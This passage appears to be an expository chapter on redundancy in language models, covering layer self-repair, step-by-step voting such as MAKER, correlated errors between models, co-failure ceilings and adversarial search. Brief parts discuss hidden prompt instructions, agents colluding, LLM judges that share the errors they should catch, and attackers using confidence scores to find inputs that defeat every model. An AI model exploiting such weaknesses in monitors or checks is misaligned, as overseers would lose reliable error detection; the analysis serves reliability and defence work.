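A language model can contain redundancy that nobody planned, unlike the Shuttle and the A330, whose engineers chose which parts to duplicate. The model's layers run in sequence, and each adds its output to a running result that all later layers can use, so if one layer fails to contribute something, another may supply it. A developer can also get redundancy from a single model more directly, by running it several times and comparing the answers.

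### Spare parts in the network

Researchers look for spare capacity by removing a component and measuring how the rest of the network responds. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed single attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, while a model was recalling facts. A later layer often contributed more and partly compensated for the missing one. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the ability to compensate arose without training on missing parts.

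*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) later found this self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied so much between prompts that it sometimes overcorrected. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy at predicting the next word. Damage to the first and last layers did the most harm.

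Some individual weights have no backup elsewhere in the model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues removed a single weight, one of the billions of numbers that make up a Llama model. The model could no longer write coherent text, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing about 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered its accuracy by only a few percentage points. A second copy on another machine would protect an agent if a memory fault corrupted such a weight, because the same fault is unlikely to occur on both machines.

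Neither kind of redundancy offers much protection against bad inputs. When a layer is missing, the remaining layers still receive a valid input and may hold the information needed to respond correctly. When a customer has typed a hidden instruction into an address line, all the layers are intact but process the same compromised text. Self-repair can also make unwanted behaviour harder to remove, because a later component may partly restore it after a developer removes the component that seems to cause it.

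### From whole answers to single steps

The usual way to get redundancy from one model is to run it repeatedly. In 2022 Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, in which a model works through a problem several times, with some randomness, and the most common final answer is chosen. The method relies on correct lines of reasoning agreeing on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) puts the gains at 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at 11.0 and 12.2 points on two other mathematics tests.

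Self-consistency takes one vote, on the final answer, but a long task needs a vote at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that takes this approach to an extreme. It was developed at the AI laboratory of the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves. MAKER solved the puzzle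 with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

It did so by having the model make one move per call. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call. No prompt included the rest of the history, so a long record of past moves could not cause errors.

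For each move, the program collected replies until one answer had three more votes than any other. It sampled the first reply at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1, so there was little randomness. If a reply ran over 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or had the wrong format, the program discarded it and asked again.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Let *p* be the chance that one reply is wrong, and *k* the lead that an answer needs. In the worst case all the wrong replies agree, and the vote is a race between two answers. The wrong one then wins with probability

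*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, got about 0.22 per cent of moves wrong in preliminary tests. At that rate, trying each move once would lead to about 2,300 expected errors over the whole puzzle. An ordinary two-out-of-three vote would still leave about 15. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, a wrong answer is accepted on about one move in 93 million, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is 98.9 per cent. This method needs only slightly more replies than an ordinary vote that always takes three, because the first three replies agree on more than 99 per cent of moves and the program requests extra ones only for the rest.

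The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the job. For a 95 per cent chance of success at the same error rate, a million steps need a lead of three and a billion steps need four. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as

*c* × *s* × *k* / (*v* × (1 − 2*p*))

where *c* is the price of one reply, *s* the number of steps and *v* the share of replies that survive the discard rule. Since *k* grows with the logarithm of *s*, the cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. The formula also shows why they gave each call a single move. If one call makes many moves, two correct replies have to match on all of them, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially. At this error rate, calls of 1,000 moves would cost about six times as much as single moves, and calls of 10,000 moves more than two billion times as much.

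The team also used this formula to choose a model. They tried ten set-ups on a sample of moves and projected the cost of the full puzzle with each. Five of the results show that price per token is a poor guide to total cost.

| Model | Moves wrong | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
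| GPT-4.1 nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |

GPT-4.1 nano's price per token is a quarter of GPT-4.1 mini's, but using it would have cost 12 times as much because it needs many more votes. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, got every move wrong, so no amount of voting would have helped. Meyerson and colleagues did not use the cheapest option, gpt-oss-20B, because the service hosting it was less dependable than OpenAI's. The $3,500 figure is a projection from the sample, not the final bill.

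One flawless run cannot confirm the 98.9 per cent figure, since a system that finished only half its attempts would have an even chance of producing one. The voting record is better evidence, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds, much as the theory predicts.

### What made it work

The prompt contained a complete procedure for solving the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. These two rules determine all of the million moves, so the model never had to plan, and every call had exactly one right answer.

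Meyerson and colleagues say openly that they set out to test execution, which means following a strategy, rather than insight, which means finding one. They add that language models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one. Cognizant likewise describes the achievement as the execution of a known plan. Some object that a short program could solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that the solution was never the point, and that a task with known answers is a good place to measure errors. That is fair, but the experiment therefore provides the least evidence about the work people most want agents to do, where no program exists and nobody can write out the steps in advance.

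An ordinary program also did some of the checking. The paper describes the discard rule as a check of length and basic format, but the code in its appendix rejects any reply whose position does not contain each of the disks from 1 to 20 exactly once, so replies that lost or duplicated a disk were not counted in the vote. This check acted as a guard, like the one that counts customers in the database job. It is unclear how much of the success was due to this check, because the paper does not separate it from the other format rules.

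The discards mattered mainly because of shared errors. Before the full run, the team had the model answer the same 10,000 moves twice and found none that it got wrong both times. This was a weak test, because with about 22 errors expected in each run, there was an 11 per cent chance of seeing no overlap even if one error in ten was shared. In the full run, the team allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens for the first two votes on each move so that it could study what the discard rule removed. If errors were independent and equally likely on every move, both votes should have been wrong on one or two moves at most. Without the discard rule, and with a program that repaired badly formatted answers, both votes were wrong on many more moves than that.

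Long replies were a sign of confusion. Roughly one in 1,000 replies of up to about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in ten longer replies. In one example, the model misread the position and then repeatedly contradicted itself about which move was legal until it ran out of space. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they clustered on particular moves, where they could have outvoted the right answer. A developer who repairs malformed answers instead of discarding them may therefore be counting the votes most likely to be wrong together.

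Small steps also restrict what each call can see and do. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that this would make an agent easier to isolate and audit, and its parts less able to collude. These benefits come from limited access, so a developer could have them without voting. The experiment did not test them. It also did not test resistance to hidden instructions, because nothing in the puzzle came from an outsider.

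### The move that took 18 votes

Most moves needed three votes, but move 10,241 needed 18. One peg held only disk 13, and another held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. The position was written as a list from bottom to top, but in the wrong replies that the paper prints, the model read it from the wrong end. It took disk 14 to be the top of its stack and moved disk 13 onto it.

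The wrong votes were split between two answers. Both made the same illegal move, but one put disk 13 at the start of the list and the other put it at the end, and votes counted together only if the whole reply matched. If the vote had been on the move alone, these votes would have been combined, making it harder for the right move to win. The team drew further replies after the decision and confirmed that the right answer's lead kept growing, so its win was not luck. Still, the requirement to write out the full position seems to have helped by splitting the wrong votes, and a task with short answers would not offer that help.

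Meyerson and colleagues found no reason why a few moves were so much harder than others, and they warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task. Their formula assumes that every step is equally difficult, the condition that Eckhardt and Lee showed to be necessary for independence. If the model gave the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time on just one move, that answer would win 23 per cent of the time with a required lead of three, and the chance of finishing the puzzle would drop from 98.9 to about 76 per cent. A longer lead would help only if the right answer were still more common than the wrong one.

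*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, classes MAKER's voting as stochastic redundancy because its protection comes from repeated random draws. In the networks the paper analyses, logical checks determine each answer. Repeated draws are enough only if there is no step at which the model is usually wrong, and a developer can seldom establish this before the job is done.

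A second experiment, on multiplying large numbers, left more decisions to the models. Some calls proposed ways to split the problem, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. As the number of votes grew, accuracy reached 100 per cent on five-digit numbers and 95 per cent on six-digit numbers. Meyerson and colleagues call these results preliminary. Multiplication still has only one right answer, and neither experiment tested tasks such as drafting a plan, which can have several good answers.

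### A figure that assumes independence

Patel and colleagues, at the software company Lyzr, make a much broader claim than Cognizant does. In manufacturing, "six sigma" means at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their Six Sigma Agent is supposed to reach that standard in business tasks such as checking invoices, routing customer complaints and analysing contracts, using cheap models that each get 5 per cent of actions wrong.

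The design resembles MAKER's. A planner splits the job into small actions, and five runs spread over GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash attempt each one. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "$5M" and "$5,000,000". If the largest group has at least 60 per cent of the answers, a language model picks the best one in it. Otherwise the system adds runs, up to 13.

According to an appendix, the error figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which gives the chance that most of the runs fail if each fails independently. For five runs, the formula gives an error rate of 0.116 per cent. For 13 runs, it gives about 1.0 per million, but the paper reports 3.4 per million, which is the manufacturing target. To demonstrate a rate of 3.4 per million by testing, the company would have needed nearly 900,000 actions in a row without an error.

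The voting rule would not reach the target even if the runs were independent. Three matching wrong answers out of five make 60 per cent of the votes, which is enough to win without further runs. If wrong runs agree, as assumed in the formula, this happens more than 1,100 times in a million. Some passages of the paper describe a three-to-two split as a reason to add runs, which contradicts its algorithm. Under that rule, four or five wrong answers would still win in the first round about 30 times in a million.

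The larger problem is that errors were not independent in the paper's own measurements. The correlation between the errors of two runs was 0.42 for a single model, 0.18 when the temperature was varied and 0.08 for models from different companies, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. Patel and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error rate for correlated runs, which includes a term equal to the correlation multiplied by the error rate of a single run. With a correlation of 0.08 and an error rate of 5 per cent, the limit is about 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the theory does not show that it is near 3.4 per million.

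The paper nevertheless concludes that the design could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, apparently because of an algebra error. When the same limit is solved correctly for 13 runs, it guarantees the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005, which is less than a thousandth of the lowest value the company measured.

The split votes show a similar pattern. If every run had an independent 5 per cent chance of error, two or more of the five would be wrong on 2.3 per cent of actions. The paper reports contested votes on about 11 per cent, with the highest share in contract analysis. Some of these votes may have split only because the program failed to group correct answers together. The rest suggest that some actions are much harder than others, which is when voting helps least.

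*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.53 to 0.69, between the errors of GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model. The models judged how questions on prediction markets had turned out, and each was right about 82 per cent of the time. With independent errors, a majority vote would have raised accuracy by nine points, to about 91 per cent, but the actual gain was one point. Judging an outcome from news reports is harder and vaguer than reading a line of an invoice, so these values may not apply to Lyzr's tasks. They do show that a company cannot assume a low correlation because its models come from different developers.

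Patel and colleagues accept that voting cannot correct a bias that all the runs share. In one of their examples, five runs split three to two on whether a security flaw was critical. Voting settled on "critical", but the split also prompted a review by a person, which seems a better use of disagreement.

### Asking the question in different ways

Repeated runs may share errors because they use the same prompt wording. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt, so that one unlucky phrasing does not affect every vote. Rosales and Miret (2025) tested a stronger version of this idea in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*. They had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each question, had one model answer all three, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a vote among three models that answered the same interpretation.

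The yes-or-no questions came from three public sets: BoolQ (general reading), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and PubMedQA (medical research). Varying the interpretation did better than varying the model. With OpenAI's models, the vote across interpretations scored on average 1.4 points below its best member, and the vote across models scored 3.7 points below. With Meta's Llama models, the vote across interpretations scored 11 points above its best member, while the vote across models scored 10.5 points below.

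The Llama result is hard to accept as it stands. On StrategyQA, Llama 2 answered only 6 to 10 per cent of the questions correctly under each interpretation, far below chance, probably because many of its replies contained no recognisable yes or no. The vote was right on 54 per cent, but a vote can be right only if at least one member is, and by these scores that was true of at most 24 per cent of the questions. The published scores for the members and for the vote must therefore come from different ways of reading the replies, and that difference may explain some of the 11-point gain.

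The results for OpenAI's models are more believable and more modest. They also include a comparison with the simplest option, asking GPT-4 the original question once.

| | GPT-4 asked once | GPT-4, vote across three interpretations | Vote across three OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% |
| StrategyQA | 74.9% | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| PubMedQA | 68.5% | 81.8% | 92.8% |

On BoolQ and StrategyQA, GPT-4 alone scored higher than either vote. Varying the interpretation was only slightly better than mixing models on both sets, and this advantage depended on knowing that GPT-4 was the strongest model. On BoolQ, the two GPT-3.5 models scored 73 and 66 per cent when voting across interpretations, while the mixed team scored 77 per cent. On PubMedQA, the mixed team beat GPT-4's vote across interpretations, but one of the GPT-3.5 models beat both with nearly 100 per cent. Rewriting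 the question had already raised that model's score from 42 to 99 per cent before any vote.

Given this finding, an owner with one strong model may gain more by varying the question than by adding weaker models to the vote, but should first check whether the strong model does better with a single plain question. The evidence is limited because the models tested are several generations old and answering yes-or-no questions is very different from an agent's work.

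Giving each run a different interpretation of the request may be more useful for finding out what the user meant. Rosales and Miret judged a third of a random sample of BoolQ questions to be ambiguous. In the database job, an instruction to move "active customers" could mean customers with an open account or those who bought something in the past year. Runs given different readings will produce different lists, and the agent can then ask the owner which one is right before it moves anything.

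## Experiments on combining different models

Models from different companies might fail on different questions, because each company chooses its own training data and methods. Two groups tested this in 2025 by comparing many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Both found that models share many errors and that more accurate models share more of them.

### Errors that two models share

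Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the first, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, with four options per question, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and their ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

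Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or if both were more accurate. On the four-option leaderboard, the rate of matching was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and 13 or 14 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the ten-option leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered somewhat more than accuracy. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

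This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two models that are both wrong on one question in 1,000 score 100 per cent if they always give the same wrong answer, while two that are both wrong on a third of all questions can score much lower if their wrong answers vary. More accurate models err on fewer questions, and those may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. This could explain part of the rise in matching.

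Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on at least 81 per cent of questions, simply because both are usually right. The measure is therefore

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to all the options. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Such models score 0 on the measure. For two models with 90 per cent accuracy on four-option questions, expected agreement is 81.3 per cent, so if their observed agreement is 94 per cent, they score 0.68.

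Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

The correction removes one possible cause of misleading results, but the measure still combines agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones. A plausible wrong option also raises the score of any two models that choose it, even if they have nothing else in common.

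An ensemble can average numerical answers instead of voting on them, but shared errors limit this too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

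If *k* forecasts have equally variable errors with pairwise correlation ρ, averaging them leaves ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k* of a single forecast's error variance. For three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77, that is 85 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the errors were independent. Averaging also cannot remove a shared bias, and all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

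The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models' reasoning is. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so an unpredictable event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered "about 50 per cent" to everything would have almost perfectly correlated errors. But unpredictable events don't explain all of the models' errors, because the combined forecasts of people on Metaculus had about half the squared error of the best model's forecasts.

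### A ceiling on choosing between answers

An ensemble of many models can fail in ways that comparing them two at a time does not reveal. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore measured the co-failure rate of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small open models.

The co-failure rate limits other rules as well as votes. Routers pick a model for each question, and cascades ask a cheap model first and pass the question to a stronger one if the cheap model seems unsure. Like a vote, both return one of their members' answers, so they must be wrong whenever every member is wrong. The accuracy of any such rule is therefore at most

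1 − co-failure rate

A perfect selector, which always picks a right answer if any member has one, would reach this ceiling. Its gain over the best single model is the share of questions the best model gets wrong minus the co-failure rate. Chen acknowledges that the ceiling comes from older work on ensembles and says its application to language models is new.

The ceiling does not apply to a rule that produces a new answer. If one draft of a migration plan has a mistake only in its first half and another only in its second, an editor could combine the two good halves. The ceiling also does not apply to averages, because a forecast that is too high and one that is too low can average to the right number.

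Developers often measure the correlation between pairs of models, but this does not determine the co-failure rate. Chen's proof uses three models that are each wrong half the time. Any two of them are wrong together a quarter of the time, as independent models would be. Four questions are enough to construct two cases that meet these conditions but have different co-failure rates.

| Question | Models that are wrong in team A | Models that are wrong in team B |
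|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both teams, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on one. Team A's co-failure rate is zero, while team B's is 25 per cent. The rate would be 12.5 per cent if the three models were fully independent.

However, a low co-failure rate does not guarantee an accurate majority vote. A vote of three fails when at least two members are wrong, so team A's vote succeeds on only one question in four and team B's on three in four. The vote's failure rate is the sum of the three pairs' joint failure rates minus twice the co-failure rate. The two teams have the same pair rates, so the team with the higher co-failure rate has the more accurate vote. The co-failure rate shows how well a perfect selector could do, but a developer who plans to use a majority vote has to measure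 the vote's accuracy directly.

### Sixty-seven models

Chen's main test used 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of them, a co-failure rate of 5.2 per cent. No smaller team drawn from these models could have a lower rate, because all its members would still be wrong on those 17 problems.

Chen tested whether the correlation between pairs of models could predict this figure. The calculation assumed that each question has a hidden difficulty that affects all the models, and that each model's result also depends on chance specific to that model. When the strength of the shared difficulty was set to match the correlation between pairs, the predicted co-failure rate was about 2.1 per cent. A more detailed version, fitted to every pair separately, predicted 2.3 per cent. The ratio of the actual rate to the predicted rate grew with the number of models,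 from 1 for two models to about 2.5 for all 67. This would be expected if nearly every model fails on the same few questions, which would act like the shared causes in the beta-factor model.

The size of the gap is uncertain because it is based on 17 questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the co-failure rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. Chen also says that an earlier version of the analysis used the wrong kind of correlation and found a 32-fold gap instead of a 2.5-fold one. Some of the 17 questions may also have a faulty answer key, or the grading program may have failed to recognise correct answers. If ten of the questions were misgraded, the true rate would be about 2 per cent.

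The results on other tests depended heavily on whether the models had a list of options to choose from.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model right | At least one model right | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| GPQA science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA science, free response | 18 | 79 | 77% (best of 11) | 87.3% | 12.7% |

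The last two rows are especially informative because the free-response questions were multiple-choice questions with the options removed. All 18 models failed ten of the 79 free-response questions, a co-failure rate of 12.7 per cent, when a panel of five language models graded the answers by majority vote. The rate is 24 per cent if an answer counts as right only when all five judges accept it, and 4 per cent if one judge is enough. Chen had to leave out many of the hardest questions because some models gave no complete answer, so the true rate may be higher than 12.7 per cent.

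An agent's work usually resembles free response, because the agent must come up with a command itself rather than pick from a list known to contain a correct one. The zero in the multiple-choice row is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent's members would all fail. The other rows are not direct estimates either, because the problems were difficult and most steps in a job like the database migration are easy.

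Choosing the right model for each question is a separate problem. Chen tested four routers with a smaller group of 15 models on a mixture of mostly easy questions. The best single model answered 92.3 per cent correctly, and a perfect selector would have reached 96.7 per cent, a gain of 4.4 points. A simple router that learned from the words in each question captured about 9 per cent of that gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from none. Two routers that were more elaborate did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5 mini, read a summary of every model's strengths and sent every question to the best model.

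Chen attributes this to questions containing few clues about which model will be right when the strong ones disagree. That seems plausible for questions that most models answer correctly. Routers might work better on the mathematics and science sets in the table, where the possible gains were 11 and 15 points, but Chen did not test them there.

A developer can still use the ceiling to avoid wasted work. Suppose the best model is right on 94 per cent of a graded sample, and all the models fail on 4 per cent. The ceiling is then 96 per cent, so a perfect router could add only two points, which may not justify building one. The developer needs correct answers for the sample, and the sample must be large enough to estimate how often all the models fail together.

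### When the weaker members have the votes

In a benchmark on Colombian law, a vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of 305 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, attribute the vote's lower score to shared errors. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

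The models' unequal ability is also part of the explanation. Their accuracy ranged from 58 to 91 per cent, but each had one vote. The vote was about ten points more accurate than the average model but less accurate than four of the 15. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised rule could recover the correct answers that some models gave, but they report results only for an equal vote. An owner who had tested the models could have given Gemini more weight, and with enough weight the vote would at least have matched Gemini alone.

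The benchmark also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. That is a valid ceiling for a perfect selector, but it is almost no evidence of how much law the models know between them. Each question had four options, so if 15 people guessed independently, at least one of them would be right on 98.7 per cent of questions. The figure therefore doesn't support the conclusion of Manrique and colleagues that the group as a whole "knows" the answer.

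Co-failure rates can reflect flaws in the test as well as weaknesses in the models. Of the five questions that every model missed, one asked about a government resolution that the models had not received, and another was ambiguous. A third concerned a disputed point of legal doctrine, and in the other two the right answer was an option like "both" or "none". At least two of the five shared failures therefore had more to do with the test than with the models.

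Manrique and colleagues also found that Claude Opus's answers resembled Gemini's more than those of Claude Sonnet, and concluded that models of similar ability resemble each other more than models from the same company do. This fits the results from 2025, but they measured plain agreement. Two accurate models agree often because both are usually right, and Goel and colleagues designed their measure to remove this effect.

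A vote among three models has the same weakness if two of them are poor. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a system that looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists its official hazard codes. Three models read the same saved page, and the system kept each code that at least two reported. They tested nine substances ten times each. On the seven that had more than one code, GPT-5 mini never failed in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The vote failed once in 70 runs, which was far better than the Qwen model but no better than GPT-5 mini alone.

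If the two weaker models had failed independently, they would have failed together about three times and could have outvoted GPT-5 mini. They never failed together, but this is weak evidence of useful diversity because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's came from three others. With so few substances, the failures had a better than even chance of not overlapping.

The vote's one failure had a different cause. Gemini gave no answer because of a server error, and the rule for a missing member then required both remaining models to agree, rather than two out of three. The vote failed because Qwen left out a code. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend testing the combining rule as thoroughly as the models, including how it handles an unavailable model. They also calculate that a voter that itself failed 5 per cent of the time would erase most of the vote's advantage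 over the middle model.

Voting on each code separately, unlike voting on the whole list, can produce the right list even when every model's list is wrong. If each of three models leaves out a different code, every code still gets two votes. The ceiling then applies to each code instead of to the list. An agent that copies customer accounts could vote on each field of a row in the same way. Voting on parts isn't always better, though. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, requiring the whole reply to match helped because it split the votes for wrong answers.

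### Measures of diversity

A developer might try to choose a good team of models by measuring how diverse its members are. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested five measures used for this purpose. (This is a different Kim from the lead author of the 2025 study.) The test covered 30 models and all 31,900 possible teams of two, three or four, using 356 questions from MMLU-Pro.

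In every team, other members correctly answered some questions that the best member missed, but a vote was more accurate than the best member in only 10 per cent of the 4,060 teams of three. This comparison slightly favours the best member, because it was chosen and tested on the same questions. When Kim chose the best member using half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote was more accurate 19 per cent of the time.

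Most of the diversity measures largely measured accuracy. One counts the questions on which at least one of two models is wrong. Across teams of three, its rank correlation with the members' average error rate was 0.99, so a developer who used it to pick the most "diverse" team would mostly be picking weak models.

Another problem is that some of the measures cannot vary separately. For any two models, the average error rate equals the share of questions that both get wrong plus half the share that only one gets wrong. If two models average a 20 per cent error rate and both fail on 15 per cent of questions, exactly one is wrong on 10 per cent. If both fail on only 5 per cent, exactly one is wrong on 30 per cent. So for a given average accuracy, more disagreement is the same thing as fewer joint failures.

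After adjusting for accuracy, Kim found that only the rate at which pairs of members failed together had a stable relationship to the success of the vote. Teams with more joint failures gained less from voting. The relationship was modest, weaker on hard questions, and almost absent in one smaller group of models from Chinese developers. The rate at which all members failed was a much weaker predictor. This fits the arithmetic of teams A and B, since two wrong members are enough to defeat a vote of three.

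Joint failures were also poor at identifying the few teams whose vote would beat their best member. Given one winning team and one losing team, the measure would rank the winner higher about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. To find out whether a particular team is worth using, a developer therefore has to test its vote on questions that were not used to choose the team.

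### Where combining models helps

A vote among different models can be more accurate than a vote among repeated runs of one model if the models are about equally good. Chen compared the two methods using six models that scored between 74 and 86.5 per cent on MMLU-Pro, with the repeated runs coming from the best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated runs. With three answers in each vote, the mixed models scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. The gain varied with how Chen divided the samples, but it was positive in all 60 divisions. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant.

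Without this matching, the result reversed. Chen formed all 455 possible teams of three from the 15-model group, and the vote was on average ten points worse than the team's best member on MMLU-Pro and two points worse on the easier mixture of questions. In the experiments with independently written programs, too, no vote beat the best program or model.

A combination can also save money. In one of Chen's cascades, GPT-5 nano answered each question five times, and the system passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers did not agree well enough. Disagreement was a good sign of error. The cascade was about 11 percentage points more accurate than a system that sent questions to Opus at random for the same total cost. The cheap model only has to be inconsistent when it is wrong, so the two models do not need to fail independently.

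The largest potential gains come when a right answer can be identified by some means other than a vote. On Chen's programming problems, the best single model solved 82.5 per cent, while 92.1 per cent were solved by at least one model. A developer with a reliable set of tests could run every model's program and keep one that passed, which would add nearly ten percentage points to the best model's score, even if most of the models were wrong.

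The tests have to be strict, because every extra model adds another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Suppose a test has a 5 per cent chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others. If 18 models all fail on a problem, there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one wrong answer passes, compared with 5 per cent for a single model.

A language model is a less dependable checker than a test program, because it may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a Llama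 model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, can share errors too.

In the database job, a program that checked payments and balances could choose among versions of an account proposed by several models. It could not check whether "Ana García López" has one surname or two, so if all the models made the same mistake, the wrong name would go into the new database.

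## Experiments in which something searches for the failure

The experiments that compared combinations of models used questions fixed in advance and did not search for ones that every member would get wrong. An attacker looks for such questions, and training can unintentionally lead to them if it rewards a model for high scores from an imperfect judge.

Suppose each record in the database job has 20 yes-or-no features that a customer can control, such as whether the name contains a hyphen or the address has a second line. Of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, all three members mishandle only one, and it is the same one. If every combination is equally likely, a job with 1,000 accounts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing it. A tester who tries records at random will need about a million attempts on average to find it.

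Now suppose the agent reports how confident its members are, and their confidence drops a little each time a record matches one more feature of the fatal combination. An attacker can change one feature at a time and keep only the changes that lower the confidence. Twenty trials are enough to find the fatal record. The joint failure rate on random records is still one in a million, so that rate does not reflect how easy the search is. Hiding the confidence figures would force the attacker back to guessing, but at a tenth of a cent per attempt, a million guesses would cost about $1,000.

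### Pictures designed to fool a classifier

Image classifiers assign pictures to categories such as "cat" or "ship". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier that labeled the original correctly now mislabels it. To search for one, an attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate how to change each pixel to make the right label less likely, change the pixels slightly in that way, and repeat. Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that a picture designed to fool one classifier often fools others.

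An ensemble might help if a change that fools one member doesn't fool the others. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of weak defences. It distinguished a static attacker, who uses standard methods and doesn't know about the defence, from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. The adaptive attack beat all three combinations, either on every picture tried or with changes too small to see.

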